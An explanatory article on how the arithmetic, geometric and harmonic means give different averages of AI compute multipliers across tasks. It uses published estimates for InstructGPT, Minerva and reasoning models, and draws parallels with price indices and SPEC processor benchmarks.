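# Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means for averaging compute multipliers

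## Compute multipliers and three ways to average them

A compute multiplier measures how much a better method for building AI models is worth in computing power. If a method has a compute multiplier of 5, training an equally good model without it takes five times as much computation. A method's multiplier usually varies by task, so getting a single figure requires averaging, and the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means give different answers. Statisticians face the same choice when they average price changes for consumer price indices, as do engineers when they average a computer's speed over a set of test programs.

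### Calculating a compute multiplier

During training, a model learns from data by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications). For language models, a common estimate is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

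More training compute generally brings better scores. Researchers plot this as a scaling curve, with the score on the vertical axis and compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where equal steps to the right multiply compute by equal factors.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used such curves to compare techniques whose benefits show up on different tests. Ten more points on a mathematics benchmark and a 10% fall in a language model's prediction error have no common unit, so they converted both into training compute. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain, which is another name for the compute multiplier, and they calculate it in four steps:

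1. Take a model with training compute C and without the improvement, and measure its score, p.
2. Take a model with the same compute C and with the improvement, and measure its score, p*.
3. Estimate C', the compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C' by C.

This assumes that developers always split compute optimally between model size and data, so that C is the least compute that reaches p. On the graph, the multiplier is the horizontal distance from the improved model's point to the old scaling curve.

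Step 3 is the hard one because often nobody has trained the larger model. One way round this is to fit a line, as Davidson and colleagues did for a technique that trains a "verifier", a model that grades candidate solutions to mathematics problems, on human judgments of each reasoning step instead of on the final answer alone. The technique added about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times the compute had scored 72%, 20 points more than the smaller model's 52%. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, a gain of 8 points corresponds to a multiplier of 200 raised to the power 8/20, or about 8. Two data points are weak evidence for a line, and where the data allowed it they used a more cautious method. They found a small model with the improvement that beat a larger model without it, and took the ratio of their training compute as a lower bound on the multiplier. Many published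 multipliers therefore carry a "greater than" sign.

With baseline runs at several sizes, researchers can interpolate. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) and *LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on how models encode the position of words, both connect the baseline's results with straight segments and read C' off the resulting curve. In this usage, a multiplier of 1.15 means that the older method needs 15% more compute to reach the same loss (the prediction error, where lower is better). Straight segments make the multiplier too high when the sizes are far apart. Loss falls steeply at first and then more gently, so a straight segment between two measured points lies above the true curve and makes the baseline look worse than it is. *LeRoPE* reports this problem for its own runs, whose sizes differ by a factor of ten or more.

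A multiplier also depends on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. They therefore define the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method's performance at compute C.

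This definition fixes the old method's budget, whereas the four steps above fix the new method's. Davidson and colleagues point out that the two definitions agree only if the gain is the same at every scale. For example, with the rounded curve fits that Gundlach and colleagues publish, fixing the LSTM budget at 10¹⁶ FLOP gives a multiplier of about 7, while fixing the Transformer budget at that level gives about 15. If the old method's score levels off below p*, no amount of compute reaches p* and the multiplier does not exist. An average over tasks makes sense only if all its multipliers follow the same convention at a comparable scale.

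### Why one method has many multipliers

Some methods help with some tasks but not others. Toolformer is a language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Davidson and colleagues estimate its multiplier at above 20 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, but at 1 on translation, meaning no gain.

The other cause is the task's scaling slope, s, which is the number of points its score rises for each tenfold increase in training compute. An improvement worth g points has a multiplier of 10 to the power g/s. An 8-point gain is therefore a multiplier of 10 on a task with a slope of 8, 100 on a task with a slope of 4, and 10,000 on a task with a slope of 2. As Davidson and colleagues warn, a huge multiplier can mean that the method is very good, or only that extra compute does little for that task.

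The formula can even fail. On one set of algebra problems, chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, raised the score. Yet they calculated a multiplier of 0.05, which implies that the technique did harm. They rightly called this estimate meaningless, because the larger of the two baseline models did worse than the smaller one, which made the fitted line slope downwards.

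### Why people want one number

The main use of a single multiplier is to calculate effective compute, which is physical training compute times the compute multiplier of the methods in use. A developer who doubles physical compute and adopts methods with a multiplier of 3 has six times the effective compute. A post in the *Gradient Updates* newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, draws this as a scaling curve that moves to the left. The post concedes that the picture assumes parallel curves, meaning the same gain at every scale. The picture also assumes one curve for "capability", though in practice each task has its own.

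Forecasters need the number because they project AI progress by combining growth in physical compute with growth in the multiplier. Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute required for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The newsletter's author, who counts more kinds of improvement, guesses at a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

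Companies use effective compute in their safety policies. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities at every sixfold increase in effective compute, which it defined as a single metric combining model size, data, algorithmic progress and compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made a fourfold increase one of the triggers for a full assessment. The current version (2026) uses the idea to explain what doubling the rate of progress would mean. If a normal year brings 3 times the compute and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, a 9-fold "effective scaleup", then a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold one.

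Legislators have mostly used physical compute. The EU AI Act, for example, has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Better methods make such a threshold less effective because they let developers reach the same capability below it. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold. To decide how far to lower it, they would need a multiplier for overall capability, or at least for dangerous capabilities.

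Davidson and colleagues caution that a multiplier of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help with nearly everything, while many techniques help in only one domain. How well an average accounts for this difference depends on which tasks it includes, how much weight each gets, and which mean combines them.

### The three means

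Take n tasks with multipliers m₁ to mₙ. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by n. The geometric mean is the nth root of their product; one can also get it by averaging the logarithms and converting back, so it is the average position on the horizontal axis of a scaling graph. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the arithmetic mean of the reciprocals. For multipliers of 2 and 8:

- arithmetic: (2 + 8) / 2 = 5
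- geometric: √(2 × 8) = 4
- harmonic: 2 / (1/2 + 1/8) = 3.2

A developer who adopted this method without adding any physical compute could claim an effective-compute gain of 3.2, 4 or 5, using the harmonic, geometric or arithmetic mean respectively. Anthropic's trigger from 2025 is a fourfold gain, so the choice of mean alone would determine whether the developer had reached it.

If some tasks matter more than others, each gets a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The weighted forms are:

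- arithmetic: A = w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ
- geometric: G = m₁^w₁ × … × mₙ^wₙ
- harmonic: H = 1 / (w₁/m₁ + … + wₙ/mₙ)

When every weight is 1/n, these become the unweighted means. Equal weights are still a choice, because in a test suite with six mathematics benchmarks and one translation benchmark they give mathematics six sevenths of the total weight.

Which weights to use and which mean to use are separate decisions, and settling one leaves the other open. Here are the same two multipliers under three sets of weights:

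| Weight on the task with multiplier 2 | Weight on the task with multiplier 8 | Harmonic | Geometric | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3.2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The choice of weights and the choice of mean are easy to confuse because changing the weights can have the same effect as changing the mean. The arithmetic mean of 2 and 8 with weights of 4/5 and 1/5 is 3.2, the same as their harmonic mean with equal weights. In general, the harmonic mean of multipliers m with weights w equals their arithmetic mean with weights proportional to w/m. Two analysts can therefore get the same result using different weights and different means, and a weight has no clear meaning until its user states what it is a share of.

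In every row of the table the harmonic mean is the lowest and the arithmetic mean the highest. This holds for any positive multipliers and any weights. The proof that G cannot exceed A uses the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = mᵢ/A for each task, multiplying both sides by the task's weight, and summing over the tasks gives ln G − ln A on the left and A/A − 1, which is zero, on the right. So ln G cannot exceed ln A, and therefore G cannot exceed A.

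The other half follows from applying the same result to the reciprocals 1/mᵢ. Their arithmetic mean is 1/H and their geometric mean is 1/G, so 1/G ≤ 1/H, and therefore H ≤ G. The three means are equal only when every task with nonzero weight has the same multiplier.

The choice of mean matters more when the multipliers are further apart. For multipliers of 1.1 and 1.3, the sort of gain that a better optimizer might bring, all three means lie between 1.19 and 1.20, so the choice makes little difference. But Davidson and colleagues' figures for a single technique can range from no gain to a multiplier of several thousand.

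### Multipliers and price relatives

Price statisticians average price relatives. A price relative is an item's new price divided by its old price, so an item that falls from 10 euros to 5 has a price relative of 0.5. The counterpart for compute is the amount needed to reach a given score with the improvement, divided by the amount needed without it. This ratio is the reciprocal of the multiplier, so multipliers of 2 and 8 correspond to price relatives of 0.5 and 0.125.

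Both quantities describe the same facts, but the means trade places between them:

| Mean | Of the multipliers 2 and 8 | Of the price relatives 0.5 and 0.125 | Multiplier that the mean price relative implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5 | 0.3125 | 3.2 |
| Geometric | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Harmonic | 3.2 | 0.2 | 5 |

The arithmetic mean of price relatives is, by definition, the reciprocal of the harmonic mean of multipliers, and the harmonic mean of price relatives is the reciprocal of the arithmetic mean of multipliers. Only the geometric mean gives the same answer whether we average the multipliers directly or average the price relatives and take the reciprocal.

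When researchers report savings as percentages, it is easy to miss that the arithmetic mean of the savings corresponds to the harmonic mean of the compute multipliers. A method that cuts the compute requirement by 50% on one task and by 87.5% on another has multipliers of 2 and 8. Its average saving is 68.75%, which corresponds to a multiplier of 3.2, while the arithmetic mean of the two multipliers is 5. The same relationship matters when borrowing from price statistics, where the arithmetic mean of price relatives is called the Carli formula. Arguments for or against Carli apply to the harmonic mean of compute multipliers.

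## How a few very large multipliers move each mean

The three means differ sharply when a method helps enormously on a few tasks and barely at all on the rest. Several methods developed for the language models of 2020 to 2022 did this. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 in 2022, is one of the most extreme examples.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, or trained it further after the main run, to make it do what users asked. It first trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 examples of people following instructions. Then human raters compared several answers to the same prompt, a separate model learned to predict their ratings, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to produce answers that this model rated highly. This second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Together, the two stages took about 0.3% of GPT-3's original training compute.

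Davidson and colleagues put the multiplier above 3,900 for following instructions. It was above 130 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and on the summarisation tests CNN/DM and TLDR. They found little or no gain on many other language benchmarks.

The figure of 3,900 is 30 times 130. Human judges compared each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, and the share of comparisons a model won was its win rate. Training on examples raised the win rate by more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and RLHF then raised it further, by more than a 130-fold increase did. Multiplying the two factors assumes that the win rate rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so that adding gains in win rate corresponds to multiplying factors of compute. Nobody could check this at a factor of 3,900, because the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters)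 was only about 130 times the size of the 1.3-billion-parameter version.

Both factors are lower bounds, so the true multiplier could be higher. Davidson and colleagues nevertheless call the figure "overly optimistic", because RLHF trains the model to win the kind of comparison that the score measures. The 130 on the other three benchmarks is better evidence of a general gain, because the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests that its training did not target.

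### Minerva

Minerva is a 2022 version of Google's PaLM language model, fine-tuned on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers whose mathematical notation the developers had taken care to preserve. They also used majority voting, in which the model solves each problem many times and submits its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues estimate these multipliers:

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and majority voting |
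|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university science) | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8k (school word problems) | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple choice) | 5 | 12 |

These are point estimates from a straight line fitted to PaLM's scores, and Davidson and colleagues find some of them implausibly high. The raw results support only the weaker claim that the multiplier exceeds 67 on the two harder benchmarks, where fine-tuning alone took the 8-billion-parameter model past the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. The estimate of 1,200,000 is almost 18,000 times that lower bound, so it depends entirely on the fitted line.

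The means for fine-tuning alone, for both techniques together, and for both techniques without MATH are:

| Mean | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and majority voting | The same, without MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 444 | 300,600 | 806 |
| Geometric | 41 | 675 | 56 |
| Harmonic | 9.6 | 16 | 12 |

The arithmetic mean in the middle column is almost exactly a quarter of the MATH value. The geometric mean is far smaller, but MATH still raises it twelvefold, from 56 to 675, so taking the geometric mean reduces an outlier's effect without eliminating it. The harmonic mean hardly changes.

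We can measure how much each task matters by asking by what percentage the mean rises if that task's multiplier rises by 1%. For the arithmetic mean the answer is the task's share of the sum of the multipliers. For the geometric mean it is 1/n whatever the value, and for the harmonic mean it is the task's share of the sum of the reciprocals. With majority voting, the shares are:

| Task | Multiplier | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
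|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,200,000 | 99.8% | 25% | 0.0003% |
| OCWCourses | 2,400 | 0.2% | 25% | 0.2% |
| MMLU-STEM | 12 | 0.001% | 25% | 33% |
| GSM8k | 6 | 0.0005% | 25% | 67% |

The damage from a measurement error therefore depends on which multiplier is wrong. If the MATH multiplier is 1,000 times too high and should be 1,200, correcting it lowers the arithmetic mean from 300,600 to about 900 and the geometric mean from 675 to 120, while the harmonic mean stays at 16. In general, an error by a factor of k on one of n tasks changes the geometric mean by a factor of k^(1/n). For k = 1,000, that factor is 5.6 with four tasks and 2 with ten.

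An error in the smallest multipliers changes the harmonic mean most, and this data may contain one. Elsewhere in their paper, Davidson and colleagues give the combined multiplier on science benchmarks as 30, which matches neither the 6 nor the 12 in their table. If 30 were right for both GSM8k and MMLU-STEM, the harmonic mean would rise from 16 to 60 and the geometric mean from 675 to about 1,270, while the arithmetic mean would barely change.

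### Tasks with no gain

The harmonic mean of n multipliers is at most n times the smallest one, because the sum of their reciprocals is at least the reciprocal of the smallest. If a fraction z of the tasks has a multiplier of 1, the harmonic mean is at most 1/z, however large the other multipliers are.

A published example is memory retrieval, which lets a model look up similar passages in a database while it predicts the next word. Davidson and colleagues found a multiplier of 43 on one dataset, up to 17 on a second and almost no gain on two more. If we count "almost no gain" as 1, the arithmetic mean is 15.5, the geometric mean 5.2 and the harmonic mean 1.9.

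The source doesn't report how many InstructGPT benchmarks showed no gain, so any average requires an assumption about the share of tasks with each multiplier. The first row below assumes ten tasks: one with a multiplier of 3,900, three with 130 and six with 1. The second row adds ten more tasks with a multiplier of 1.

| Assumed tasks | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 3,900, three at 130, six at 1 | 430 | 9.8 | 1.7 |
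| One at 3,900, three at 130, sixteen at 1 | 215 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

Doubling the number of tasks in this way halves the arithmetic mean and reduces the geometric mean to its square root. The harmonic mean is close to its ceiling in both rows (10/6 and 20/16). The geometric mean puts InstructGPT above the fourfold trigger in Anthropic's 2025 policy for the first set of tasks and below it for the second. The average of about 30 that some forecasters have assigned to InstructGPT lies between the geometric and arithmetic means for both sets.

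Real proportions are hard to estimate because the published tasks are not a random sample. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers may be tempted to report the benchmarks on which their method does best, and are more likely to include a comparison with extra compute if it makes the method look good. Published lists therefore probably contain too few tasks without a gain, which makes all three means too high.

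Values below 1 are worse still for the harmonic mean. For chain-of-thought prompting, Davidson and colleagues calculated multipliers on eight benchmarks. Seven lie between 1.2 and 2, and the eighth is the meaningless 0.05 for the algebra problems. Without the 0.05, all three means lie between 1.46 and 1.50. With it, they are:

- arithmetic: 1.32
- geometric: 0.97
- harmonic: 0.32

The harmonic mean now implies that asking a model to reason step by step hurts as much as cutting its training compute by two thirds, although the technique helped on every benchmark.

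### The rule for lognormal multipliers

If multipliers are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, an exact rule gives the distance between the means. Let μ be the mean of the natural logarithms and s their standard deviation. The geometric mean is G = exp(μ).

The arithmetic mean is the average of exp(x), where x is normally distributed. To calculate it, we multiply the normal density by exp(x), which adds x to the exponent. Completing the square gives:

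x − (x − μ)²/(2s²) = μ + s²/2 − (x − μ − s²)²/(2s²)

The last term describes the same bell curve, moved to the right by s². Moving a curve does not change the area under it, so the average is exp(μ + s²/2). The same calculation for exp(−x) gives exp(−μ + s²/2) as the average of the reciprocals, and therefore:

- A = G × exp(s²/2)
- H = G × exp(−s²/2)

So the geometric mean lies exactly midway between the other two on a logarithmic scale. Roughly two thirds of tasks have a multiplier within a factor of exp(s) of G, which makes this factor a convenient measure of spread. For a geometric mean of 10:

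| Typical factor, exp(s) | s | Harmonic | Geometric | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 9.95 | 10 | 10.05 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 7.9 | 10 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 5.5 | 10 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.7 | 10 | 142 |

In the last row, the harmonic mean is below 1 because a lognormal distribution with this spread gives about a sixth of the tasks a multiplier below 1, meaning that the method makes them worse. This distribution poorly describes a method that usually either helps or does nothing.

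The shift by s² also shows that, in the last row, half of the arithmetic mean comes from the roughly 1% of tasks with multipliers more than 200 times the geometric mean. A benchmark suite of ten or twenty tasks will probably contain none of these, in which case its arithmetic mean will be much too low and will jump if someone adds one.

For the seven usable chain-of-thought multipliers, s is 0.16, and the rule predicts their arithmetic and harmonic means correctly to two decimal places. For Minerva with majority voting, s is 4.9, and the rule predicts an arithmetic mean of more than 100 million, which is impossible because the largest of the four values is 1.2 million. The rule describes a whole population of tasks, and we can learn little about that population from four tasks with such widely spread multipliers.

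### Outliers in processor benchmarks

Computer engineers have dealt with outliers in geometric means for decades. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, publishes suites of test programs for comparing processors. For each program, testers divide a reference machine's running time by that of the machine under test, and the overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios.

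The first suite, from 1989, had ten programs. One of them, matrix300, only multiplied matrices and spent 99% of its time in a single line of code. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, reports that an improved compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) made matrix300 more than 9 times faster on an IBM workstation. The new compiler had essentially no effect on eight of the other programs. Matrix300's ratio reached 729.8, while the others ranged from just over 30 to just over 140. A ninefold gain on one program in ten raises the geometric mean by 25%.

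Brian Case wrote in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* (1992) that matrix300 "carried too much weight" in the overall score, even though the optimization was legitimate and useful. SPEC dropped the program from its 1992 suites and doubled the total number of programs to 20.

The problem came back with the 2006 suite and a program called libquantum, which simulates quantum mechanics and is easy to split across many processor cores. SPEC (2016) published a result for a Dell server on which libquantum ran 5,900 times faster than on the reference machine. The other eleven ratios ranged from 25.9 to 87.7. The official score, the geometric mean, was 68.1. Calculating the other means from the same ratios gives:

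| Mean | All twelve programs | Without libquantum |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 537 | 49 |
| Geometric | 68 | 45 |
| Harmonic | 46 | 42 |

One program in twelve therefore raised the official score by half, to a level that only two of the other programs exceeded.

Iqbal and John (2010), in *Confusion by All Means*, asked whether SPEC's use of the geometric mean had a statistical basis. The computer scientist John Mashey had defended it by arguing that test programs are a sample from a larger population and that their speed ratios are roughly lognormal. Iqbal and John checked this against the 2006 suite's results for 2,125 machines. Using the Shapiro-Wilk test for normality, they found that only 526 machines had ratios consistent with a lognormal distribution. After they removed one program, libquantum, 2,112 did. This is good evidence that libquantum caused most of the failures, but weak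 evidence that the remaining ratios are lognormal, because a test on eleven values detects only large departures from normality.

They recommend treating such outliers separately and publishing the score alongside the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the arithmetic mean). Both suggestions would work for compute multipliers too. They also propose a single score that divides the geometric mean by 1 plus the coefficient of variation, to penalise machines that do well on only one or two programs. This formula is flawed because a machine can lose points by getting faster. If the Dell server had run libquantum 120 times more slowly, matching its average ratio on the other programs, its penalised score would have been about twice as high.

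### Medians and trimmed means

The median is the middle value, so the size of an outlier does not affect it. For the Dell server it is 40 with libquantum and 39 without. But the median also does not reflect gains on fewer than half of the tasks. For both sets of InstructGPT tasks it is 1, the same as for a method that gives no gain.

With an even number of tasks, the median is the average of the two middle values, so it also depends on which mean is used. Minerva's middle values with majority voting are 12 and 2,400. Their arithmetic mean, which is the usual choice for a median, is 1,206, while their geometric mean is 170 and their harmonic mean is 24.

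A trimmed mean drops the same number of tasks from the top and the bottom and averages the rest. Dropping one task from each end of the first InstructGPT set lowers the arithmetic mean from 430 to 49, the geometric from 9.8 to 6.2 and the harmonic from 1.7 to 1.6. The arithmetic mean is still 30 times the harmonic.

Whether to trim a value depends on why it is extreme. Minerva's 1,200,000 comes from extrapolating a line far beyond the data, so there is a good case for leaving it out. Davidson and colleagues suggest that experiments could identify such inflated estimates, which researchers could then correct or exclude. InstructGPT's gain at following instructions is also exaggerated, but the method was meant to improve instruction following, so dropping the number would leave out OpenAI's main improvement.

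### Reasoning models and the evidence from 2026

Later methods have also produced uneven gains. In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first "reasoning model", which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated o1's multiplier over GPT-4o, which was probably its base model. To do this, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against training compute to OpenAI's earlier models.

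On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the multiplier was about 9. For Anthropic's step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimates on GPQA Diamond and two mathematics benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The geometric mean of 1 and 100 is also 10, while their arithmetic mean is 50.5 and their harmonic mean is about 2. With a 64,000-token thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a multiplier 4 times as high on Mock AIME, a mathematics competition test, as on GPQA Diamond.

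Epoch AI also looked at all the benchmarks for which it had scores from matching pairs of models, and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of them. One was GeoBench, in which a model guesses a photograph's location. If, for illustration, the multiplier were 1 on a tenth of tasks and 10 on the rest, the arithmetic mean would be 9.1, the geometric 7.9 and the harmonic 5.3, a spread of less than a factor of two. For a method that helps this broadly, the choice of mean matters much less than it does for InstructGPT.

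Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. Part of the gain comes from longer thinking when the model answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Benchmarks also favour questions with easily checked answers, where reasoning models do best, so 10% may understate the share of real tasks without a gain. Comparing these figures with those for InstructGPT is also risky. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if a method's gain depends on scale, its multiplier can seem to grow over time simply because models have become larger.

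The 2026 evidence of unevenness comes from comparing whole models, which can differ in training compute as well as method. Epoch AI combines benchmark scores into a capability index, with separate versions for individual fields. In a September 2026 analysis listed on its *AI software progress* page, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score, 166, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, below Fable 5.1's 167.

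## Consistency when improvements are reversed or stacked

SPEC averages speed ratios with the geometric mean, and many statistical agencies do the same with price relatives for narrow groups of goods. Outliers move the geometric mean less than the arithmetic mean, but its defenders mainly cite its consistency. Its results agree with each other when we swap the two methods being compared or stack one improvement on another, which is usually not true of the arithmetic and harmonic means.

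### Swapping the two methods

Suppose method B has a multiplier of 4 relative to method A on one task and 1/4 on another. The arithmetic mean is 2.125, so B looks more than twice as good as A. With B as the baseline, A's multipliers are 1/4 and 4, which have the same arithmetic mean, so A looks more than twice as good as B. The harmonic mean is 0.47 in both directions, which makes each method look less than half as good as the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, so the methods look equally good.

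Price statisticians call this requirement time reversal, meaning that the change in one direction times the change in the other must equal 1. Reversing a comparison turns every multiplier into its reciprocal, and the arithmetic mean of the reciprocals is 1/H. The arithmetic means of the two directions multiply to A/H, which exceeds 1 unless all the multipliers are equal. For lognormal multipliers, A/H is exp(s²), so the error grows quickly with the spread. For Minerva with majority voting, A/H is almost 19,000, when it should be 1 because adding the techniques and then removing them gives back the same model.

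On a single task, two methods' multipliers over each other are reciprocals only if both are measured at the same score. At equal budgets of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM is about 7, but the LSTM's multiplier over the Transformer is about 1/15, so the comparison fails the time reversal test even before averaging.

The arithmetic and harmonic means fail the time reversal test, but the geometric mean is not the only average that passes it. For price indices, Statistical Consultants Ltd suggest the geometric mean of the arithmetic and harmonic means, √(A × H). For multipliers of 1, 1 and 8, this formula gives 2.17, compared with a geometric mean of 2. For the reciprocals it gives 0.46, which is 1/2.17, so it passes. The median also passes when the number of tasks is odd.

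### Choosing a reference machine

Engineers met the same problem when they compared computers by normalised running times, which are running times divided by those of a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986) argued in *How not to lie with statistics* that taking the arithmetic mean of these ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and that engineers should use the geometric mean.

Three computers from an example by Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, show what can go wrong. Computer 1 runs two programs in 1 and 1,000 seconds, computer 2 in 10 and 100 seconds, and computer 3 in 20 and 20 seconds. Here are the arithmetic means of the normalised times, where a lower number means a faster computer:

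| Reference machine | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 10.01 |
| Computer 2 | 5.05 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Computer 3 | 25.0 | 2.75 | 1 |

Whichever computer serves as the reference comes out fastest. The geometric mean, however, ranks computer 3 first and the other two tied, regardless of the reference. The textbook supplement *Choosing the Right Mean* explains that the reference machine's times cancel because the ratio of two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the ratios.

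For compute multipliers, the baseline method corresponds to the reference machine. Suppose two laboratories measure the same three training methods, but one uses an LSTM as its baseline and the other an early Transformer. If both take the arithmetic mean of their multipliers, they can rank the methods differently even when their measurements agree.

Smith still rejected the geometric mean, calling it "consistently wrong" because it does not track total running time. He recommended adding up the times before normalising, which also makes the ranking independent of the reference. Fleming and Wallace's argument is therefore strongest when an analyst has only the normalised results.

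### Stacking one improvement on another

Suppose a developer adopts an improvement with multipliers of 2 and 8 on two tasks, and then another that adds multipliers of 8 and 2. Together they are worth 16 on both tasks, so every mean of the combined multipliers is 16. Multiplying the means of the separate steps gives something else:

| Mean | First improvement | Second improvement | Product | Combined multipliers averaged directly |
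|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5 | 5 | 25 | 16 |
| Geometric | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Harmonic | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10.24 | 16 |

The requirement that the last two columns agree is called chaining, or circularity. A formula that passes it also passes time reversal, because the combined change is 1 when the second step undoes the first. The formula √(A × H) passes time reversal but fails chaining. For multipliers of (1, 1, 8) followed by (1, 8, 1), it gives 2.17 at each step, for a product of 4.7, but 3.7 for the combined multipliers (1, 8, 8).

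The error can go in either direction. If both improvements have multipliers of 2 and 8, the combined multipliers are 4 and 64. Their arithmetic mean is 34, but the product of the two means is still 25. In general, the average of x × y equals the average of x times the average of y, plus the covariance of x and y, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The covariance is −9 in the first example and +9 in the second.

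Multiplying the arithmetic means of successive improvements gives the correct mean for the combined improvement if the gains are uncorrelated across tasks. The product is too high if the improvements help different tasks, and too low if they help the same ones. Harmonic means err in the opposite direction because their error depends on the covariance between the reciprocals of the multipliers.

None of this affects the basic calculation of effective compute. Doubling physical compute counts as a multiplier of 2 on every task, so it doubles all three means. Multiplying averages causes problems only when two or more of the improvements are uneven across tasks, as when forecasters project several years of progress.

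### Changing the units

The ratio of two totals passes both time reversal and chaining. In price statistics this is the Dutot formula, which divides the average new price by the average old one. Its weakness is that the result depends on the units in which goods are priced. *Counter examples*, a page in an online guide to price indices, illustrates this with two goods that both cost 1 at first. Later, one still costs 1 and the other costs 2, so the ratio of averages is 3/2. If we instead price the second good in packs of two, its price goes from 2 to 4 and the ratio becomes 5/3.

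Training compute has a common unit, FLOP, but an analyst who adds up compute requirements must still choose a target score for each task. If a method's multiplier is the same at every scale, a more demanding target multiplies that task's old and new requirements by the same factor, just as a change of unit would.

Suppose a method lowers one task's requirement from 10 units of compute to 5 and another's from 8 to 1. The total falls from 18 to 6, a threefold gain. If the analyst picks a target for the second task that takes ten times as much compute both with and without the method, the total falls from 90 to 15, a sixfold gain. The geometric mean of the multipliers, 2 and 8, is 4 in both cases.

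If an analyst needs to reach those two targets, the total should depend on them. The unit-change test is appropriate when the targets are arbitrary, such as when a benchmark is only a proxy for a wider skill.

### Why only the geometric mean passes

Let M be a formula that turns n positive multipliers into one number. Five assumptions are enough to force it to be the geometric mean:

1. M depends only on the multipliers, so a change of units cannot affect it.
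2. M is continuous, so a tiny change in a multiplier cannot make it jump.
3. M passes the chaining test: M(x₁y₁, …, xₙyₙ) = M(x₁, …, xₙ) × M(y₁, …, yₙ).
4. M is symmetric, so exchanging two tasks does not change it.
5. If every multiplier is k, then M is k.

The proof starts by splitting an improvement into n imaginary ones that each affect a single task. For example, multipliers of (2, 8) are the same as (2, 1) followed by (1, 8). By chaining, M is a product of n functions, each depending on one multiplier. By symmetry these are all the same function, h, so M = h(x₁) × … × h(xₙ).

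Applying the chaining test to one task gives h(ab) = h(a) × h(b). On a logarithmic scale, with g(u) = ln h(eᵘ), this becomes g(u + v) = g(u) + g(v), which Cauchy studied in 1821. If g(1) = c, then g(2) = 2c, g(1/2) = c/2, and in the same way g(u) = cu for every fraction u. Continuity extends this to all other numbers, so h(a) = aᶜ.

M is therefore the product of all the multipliers, raised to the power c. If every multiplier is k, then M = k^(nc), and by the fifth assumption M must equal k. So c = 1/n, and M is the geometric mean.

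Without symmetry, each task can have its own exponent, and the exponents must add up to 1. Some could still be negative, as in x₁²/x₂, which meets the other four assumptions but falls when the second task improves. If we also require M to rise whenever a multiplier rises, all exponents are positive and M is a weighted geometric mean.

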